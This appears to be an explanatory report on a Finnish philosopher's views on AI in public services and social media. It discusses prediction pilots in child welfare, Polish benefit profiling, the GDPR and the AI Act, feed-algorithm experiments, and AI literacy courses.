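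Slides from the district, Eksote, titled *Mitä tapahtui AI-testauksessa?* (2022) ("What happened in the AI testing?"), appear to describe the same pilot. Units in child welfare and in mental health and substance abuse services tested a prediction model with a partner, Avaintec. They prepared an information and consent form and instructions for viewing wide-ranging social and health records. A survey of the testers covered how the model affected their work and whether they could use the information. Their answers are useful for improving the tool, but they can't show whether its predictions were right.

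There are good reasons to treat the neighbour and the model alike. Both can be mistaken, and both only give a social worker a reason to look into the matter. A neighbour may also report a family out of prejudice, but a model may learn the same prejudice from old case records.

A neighbour's report and a model's output differ mainly in the information they draw on. The neighbour reports something she saw or heard, and a social worker can ask her about it. The model combines records that doctors and other professionals collected for other purposes, and it can do so for every family in a district at once. Parents who know this may hesitate to seek treatment for depression. Koulu and colleagues, whose example draws loosely on a trial in Espoo, point out that the GDPR restricts the reuse of data for new purposes. They also doubt that consent can always justify such systems, because vulnerable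 people may struggle to judge what they are agreeing to. A family that depends on child welfare services is one example.

Rusanen left her question open. On these grounds, it does make a difference, though more because of how much the data covers than because a machine does the evaluating. Much the same objection would apply if a social worker searched the same records by hand for every family.

Alastalo, Parviainen and Choroszewicz (2022) studied how the media and official communications presented the Espoo trial. In *Tekoälyteknologian kotoistaminen julkisiin palveluihin* ("Domesticating AI technology in public services"), they found that the news media's storytelling made the people behind the project more visible and left less room for critics.

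### When officials agree with the machine

Keeping a human in charge helps only if the human sometimes disagrees with the algorithm. According to Paju's article, unemployment officials in Poland changed fewer than one per cent of the decisions that AI proposed. Paju comments that either the algorithm is superb or humans are lazy. Neither the figure nor the comment comes from Rusanen.

The figure is correct. It comes from official data in a report by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that monitors automated decisions. But the term "AI" overstates what the system was. Mileszyk and Tarkowski, who wrote the report's chapter on Poland, call it "simple". It used a questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Poland introduced it in 2014 and scrapped it in December 2019, well before Paju's article appeared. The Constitutional Tribunal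 had ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use.

Paju leaves out a third explanation. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, so officials may have disagreed with the software more often than they overruled it. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, supports this. It finds that policy, organisation, professional factors and technology all shaped how well staff could oversee the algorithm, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the mental habits that lead people to over-rely on machines.

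A low rate of changes is therefore poor evidence about either the algorithm or the staff. A better test would be to insert known errors into the proposals and count how many the officials catch. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* makes a broadly similar argument for continuous and rigorous assessment of human control, because oversight that nobody checks may fail to protect people or even make matters worse.

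The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Koulu and colleagues explain that a decision still counts as automated if a person signs it without reviewing the grounds for it. In 2019 there was no settled practice on whether an official could approve such decisions in bulk.

### What became of the EU's proposal

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law on AI. Rusanen, whose job at the Ministry included helping to draft legislation and interpret EU rules, told FCAI that it was good to have a framework that respects human rights, and right to regulate the uses of AI instead of the technology. But she found the definition of AI problematic because the proposal's list of AI systems was already narrow and incomplete. She also noted that critics thought the package too heavy, and asked whether the EU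 was using a sledgehammer where a screwdriver would do.

Two computer science professors in the same article disagreed more openly. Teemu Roos thought the GDPR had worked surprisingly well and that the EU was the only body both powerful and genuinely interested in the subject. He said self-regulation by companies was not enough, just as environmental law would never have come from oil and gas companies. Petri Myllymäki objected that regulation often takes the form of bans, which block useful software too and let China and the United States take the lead. But he also wanted a "sheriff" for the internet, so he opposed the kind of rules rather than regulation itself. Rusanen agreed with Roos that a law was needed but was closer to Myllymäki on how heavy it should be.

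She correctly predicted a slow process with much debate and lobbying. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans on certain uses began to apply in February 2025. The Act kept the approach Rusanen had praised, placing the strictest duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. It replaced the incomplete list of techniques with a general definition of AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, decisions or other output. But the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the program in the holiday pay example would probably fall outside the definition.

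For high-risk systems, the Act comes close to "know what you are doing". Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and developers must design the systems so that these overseers can notice their own tendency to over-rely on them. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives some support to those who thought the package too heavy to apply on schedule, but it doesn't show that the duties are excessive.

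The Act does little about the exports that Rusanen criticized, because its bans cover sale and use within the EU. Separate EU rules from 2021 can require a licence to export surveillance technology that a buyer might use for repression.

As part of the package, the Commission proposed a directive on compensation in September 2022. It would have made it easier for victims to prove that a fault in the use of AI had caused their loss. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised directive on product liability is still in place. It treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help someone who wrongly lost a benefit.

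Finland passed its own rules for automated administrative decisions, in force since May 2023. An authority may let software decide a case only if the case needs no individual judgement or an official has already made that judgement. The software must follow rules that people wrote in advance, and the authority has to document the process and formally approve it before use. A model that learns its own rules from data therefore can't make the final decision under this law. An official can still use such a model for advice, as officials did with the Polish system. The AI Act's oversight duties for that arrangement are a year away.

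## What does Rusanen say AI is doing to society?

Most people encounter algorithms far more often on social media than in benefit decisions. A recommendation algorithm is software that chooses which content a person sees, usually based on what they watched, read or clicked on before. In the 2021 magazine article by Mia Paju in which Rusanen compared data analytics with "the lady next door", she also described how she thinks such software affects people.

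### Social media and the choice of news source

"People are lazy when it comes to seeking out opinions they disagree with," Rusanen said in the article, which FCAI published in English. She thinks social media algorithms strengthen this habit. They can do so without favouring any political side. If they keep offering people whatever held their attention before, those people will see few opposing opinions.

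Her example is her own cat, which she introduced to mouse-catching games on YouTube. It would now happily play them all day. It waits in front of the television until she starts the game, then swipes at the mice and tries to get inside the screen. Rusanen called the mechanism "surprisingly effective" because it works even on animals. The story illustrates how content can hold attention, but it isn't evidence about news or opinions. The cat also isn't following recommendations, since Rusanen starts the game herself. She was more seriously worried about children, and asked whether parents understand that YouTube Kids exists only to keep children watching for as long as possible.

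Rusanen also thinks readers have lost control over which views they see. A few decades ago, almost all Finns got their news from Yle, and anyone who wanted a party newspaper's view of the world had to choose that paper deliberately. "Now we are no longer able to choose," she said, because social media shows people whatever it calculates will appeal to them.

Taken literally, that is too strong. Finns can still open Yle's website, and they had fewer sources to choose from when nearly everyone relied on one broadcaster. But subscribers to a party newspaper knew which party was behind it, while people scrolling through a feed may not know why they were shown a post. Rusanen was also more careful when she warned about the consequences, saying that similar material will begin to shape how people think if they use no other sources.

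Rusanen claims that feeds narrow what people see and that this narrowing changes what they think. It is Paju, not Rusanen, who adds in the article that algorithms can, at worst, encourage extremism and polarise societies. Roos stressed the danger of promoting extremist content.

### What experiments on feeds have found

The first claim is close to the "filter bubble" hypothesis, which Eli Pariser introduced more than a decade ago. It holds that personalised selection confines people to views like their own. According to *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (2025), which reports experiments in Germany and the United States, research since then has challenged the idea that recommendation algorithms mostly create uniform opinion environments. Some studies suggest that using platforms with these algorithms makes people more polarised, but it was still unclear whether filtering news by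 ideology was the cause.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on opinions directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a copy of YouTube's interface to control the recommendations, and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. People who received more partisan recommendations did not become measurably more polarised. However, participants watched for only 23 minutes on average before answering the survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The result is good evidence against a quick effect, but Rusanen was talking about constant exposure.

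A longer experiment did find an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to one of two feeds for seven weeks in 2023. One was the platform's algorithmic feed, and the other showed posts from the accounts they followed in chronological order.

According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their opinions became more conservative. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party support and their hostility towards the other political side (affective polarisation) did not change.

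Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift. While it was on, users had started following conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed afterwards. This may explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found little effect. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, those experiments turned the algorithm off and could not show whether it had already influenced people.

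The X experiment supports Rusanen's conclusion better than her explanation. It shows that a feed can change what people think, partly through the accounts they choose to follow. The algorithm also gave traditional news outlets less prominence, Nature Asia (2026) reports, which fits her point about the decline of shared news. But the average user moved in one direction and hostility stayed the same, whereas users on the left and right should have moved apart if feeds only amplified existing preferences. The study covers one American platform in one year, so the size of the effect in Finland is unknown.

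Other researchers have changed the order of posts to see which features of a feed matter. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which the combination Rusanen described, personalisation with a reward for engagement, increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content. The paper also discusses a study that used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds without the platform's help. Moving posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and partisan hostility down the feed reduced affective polarisation, and moving them up increased it.

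A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thought that study could reconcile the mixed results, because changing how many posts people see from each side often does little, while changing how much hostility they see has a measurable effect. The researcher added that the study took place in the most heated phase of the 2024 American election and measured only short-term effects.

If this is right, the tone of a feed matters more than its range of opinions. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which contact with opposing camps can even drive people further apart. Nobody has fitted the model to data, and some experiments have found that meeting opposing views reduces hostility. Still, the model is a reason to doubt that a more varied feed would solve the problem by itself.

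### How algorithms change the structures of society

In a 2022 FCAI interview, *Understanding the ethics of AI is a necessary civic skill*, Rusanen said that algorithms "reshape the ways in which societal structures are built", and gave models of public administration as her example. She said they don't change society by suddenly creating new values or opinions about what it should be like.

A case from the City of Helsinki illustrates the idea. FCAI's *The Ethics of AI online course urges us to consider what technology should be used for* (2020) quotes Pasi Rautio, a project manager at the city, who imagined an algorithm that searches residents' health data for people at high risk of heart disease. The city could then invite them for check-ups. Residents would value health as much as before, but their relationship with the health service would change. The city would contact them first, and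 it would search the whole population using records that doctors had written to treat individual patients.

Such a system also contains assumptions about the people who use it. Rusanen said in 2021 that politicians and developers have to consider "the nature of the default citizen" around whom they organise AI-based services. If the invitations go out only by email, for example, the service misses residents who don't read their email, even though nobody decided that they matter less.

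The claim is convincing for public services, where an authority can change its procedures without anyone's opinions changing first, but less so for social media, because users of X changed their political priorities within seven weeks. Rusanen also did not explain how to measure a change in structure, which makes the general claim hard to test. She did connect structures to values, saying that algorithms force people to consider why they do things the way they do and whether they want to live in the resulting society.

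In a 2021 essay in *Tieteessä tapahtuu*, Rusanen called for dialogue between fields. She drew on two other articles in the same set. One called for researchers from different fields to discuss the goals of technology. In the other, Blomqvist, Ruckenstein and Saranto pointed out that technology does not achieve goals by itself. Rusanen therefore wanted research on practical matters too, such as how organisations can combine their different ways of working.

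In the Helsinki case, a computer scientist could measure how accurately the algorithm predicts heart disease. A lawyer would have to judge whether the city may use the records, and a social scientist would have to find out whether people invited for a check-up feel cared for or watched. The X experiment supports the same argument. The researchers discovered the political effect because they asked people about their opinions as well as looking at usage figures, which alone would have shown only that the algorithmic feed was popular.

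### AI literacy and the Ethics of AI course

Rusanen's main proposal for citizens is AI literacy. In an interview, she said people need to understand algorithms at least well enough to see how others use them and to judge whether developments are good or bad. The phrase "civic skill" comes from the interview's headline. Jan Vapaavuori, then mayor of Helsinki, had used it when the course opened in 2020.

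She gave a fuller definition in "Algoritmien aakkoset" ("The ABC of algorithms"), her chapter in *Älykäs huominen* ("The intelligent tomorrow") by Myllymäki, Rusanen and colleagues (2021). The University of Helsinki's *Learning the basics of Algorithmic Literacy* is an abridged English version. Algorithmic literacy here includes knowing how algorithms work and what follows from their use, and being able to assess the ethical principles by which people judge them and identify what makes a situation morally significant. Rusanen warned that the last of these is difficult because several factors often matter in combination. A fingerprint reader, for instance, is handy on a phone but may be unacceptable elsewhere.

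The free online course *Ethics of AI* is her most practical attempt to spread these skills. Many students had begun taking her elective course on the philosophy of AI, and officials at the Ministry of Finance were asking the same questions, but she had no up-to-date material to give them. In late winter 2019, Teemu Roos and Patrik Floréen of FCAI suggested an online course to her. She led its development, which took almost a year. The Ministry and the cities of Helsinki, Amsterdam and London were partners and contributed real cases.

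The course opened in English on 27 November 2020 and is worth two credits. The University of Helsinki's *Ethics of AI* lists seven chapters: an introduction, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), accountability, transparency, human rights, fairness and AI ethics in practice. Students read texts and complete assignments. They don't need to know how to code, though the university recommends some familiarity with machine learning. Rusanen wanted the course to suit both officials without technical training and engineers who know little about society. It has no videos, so people can complete it on a phone with a slow connection.

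In 2021 the course had more than 2,000 active students, and by the time of the 2022 interview more than 60,000 people had browsed the material. There is no figure for how many finished the course. The Finnish and Swedish versions opened only on 23 November 2021, according to the University of Helsinki's *Massive open online course Ethics of AI translated in Finnish and Swedish*. Most of the 2021 students must therefore have taken it in English, so the total is a poor guide to how many ordinary Finns it reached.

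Searches found no newer figures, although the university still offers the course. *Elements of AI*, an introductory course taught by Roos, is much bigger, with a million participants according to FCAI's *Elements of AI has introduced one million people to the basics of artificial intelligence*. An earlier article in The Nomad Today put its completion rate at 15.9 per cent and said about 2 per cent of Finns had completed it.

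The evidence that the *Ethics of AI* course changes what people know comes from Rusanen herself. She said many students had told her they hadn't realised that technical solutions raise human rights questions, or that algorithms affect privacy and the right to work. This suggests that some of them learned something, but they had chosen to take the course, and students who write to their teacher are unlikely to be typical. Searches found no independent study of whether students know more afterwards or act differently at work.

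Knowing how AI works only helps so much, since even a user who understands recommendation algorithms perfectly can't see which posts X left out. The political scientist Hanna Wass (2026) similarly argues in *Tekoälytaidoista on apua vaaleissa, mutta sääntelyä tarvitaan* ("AI skills help in elections, but regulation is needed") that AI skills help, but that without regulation AI companies could turn elections into a source of income. Rusanen would probably agree, since she welcomed the EU's plan to regulate AI. She has also said that the ethical problems of AI are "rooted deep within society", so individual algorithms can't solve them, and by the same reasoning neither can individual courses.

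### Goals as well as risks

Rusanen told Paju that she would rather focus on the good AI could do for people and the planet than on threats. Her chapter on algorithmic literacy explains why. Critics often dismiss ethics guidelines as vague and doubt that they affect the organisations that publish them. Rusanen accepted much of this but thought the critics had missed the guidelines' most important effect, which was to supply the concepts that almost everyone uses to discuss AI ethics. One-sided guidelines will therefore make the debate one-sided.

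Rusanen found AI ethics guidelines one-sided in two ways. They concentrate on humans and, until about 2018, largely ignored the environment. They also concentrate on preventing harm. A typical guideline forbids AI that discriminates, for example, but doesn't address how AI could help to build a society with less discrimination. The two tasks need different tools. Checking recruitment software for bias won't reveal whether an employer's human managers have been turning down qualified applicants for years, but software that looks for patterns in past decisions might.

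Rusanen listed other possible benefits, including supporting people with learning difficulties, preventing disease and helping with the climate crisis. She gave no evidence of how likely they are. Her own course also largely follows the principles she found in the guidelines, since avoiding harm appears in one chapter title and doing good appears in none.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports an experiment that comes close to what she had in mind. Researchers recruited 9,386 social media users between July and October 2024 and compared the platforms' usual ranking of posts with five alternatives, four designed to reduce polarisation and one to increase knowledge of the news. Of ten outcomes chosen in advance, only polarisation, positive experiences on the platform and time spent there changed significantly. Support for partisan violence, empathy between groups and political knowledge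 were among those that did not. So designers can build a feed around a social goal with some success, and users benefit without having to learn about algorithms. But someone has to choose the goal, and many people would object to a company adjusting their feeds to improve their attitudes, even with good intentions. Rusanen saw this difficulty, and wrote that AI ethics had become a matter of politics, money and power, which made a discussion of goals more necessary.

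### Generative AI

Rusanen has said much less in public about generative AI. Her clearest known remarks are in the University of Helsinki's *ChatGPT and the University panel at the Datafication Research Festival*, a summary of a panel discussion. She insisted that people should stop discussing systems like ChatGPT in terms of intelligence or consciousness. This is striking because the 2018 article she co-wrote defined intelligence in a way that could apply to machines. The summary doesn't give her reasons, and she may have been objecting to the everyday associations of the words. She, Matti Pohjonen and Jaana Hallamaa also discussed how well people can recognise bias in language models, including bias from historical records.

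She was also due to discuss ChatGPT at a public event in Helsinki on 30 March 2023, according to FCAI's *Studia Generalia* (2023), but searches found no account of what she said. They also found no dated statement by her from 2023 to 2026 on how generative AI affects schools, jobs or trust in information.
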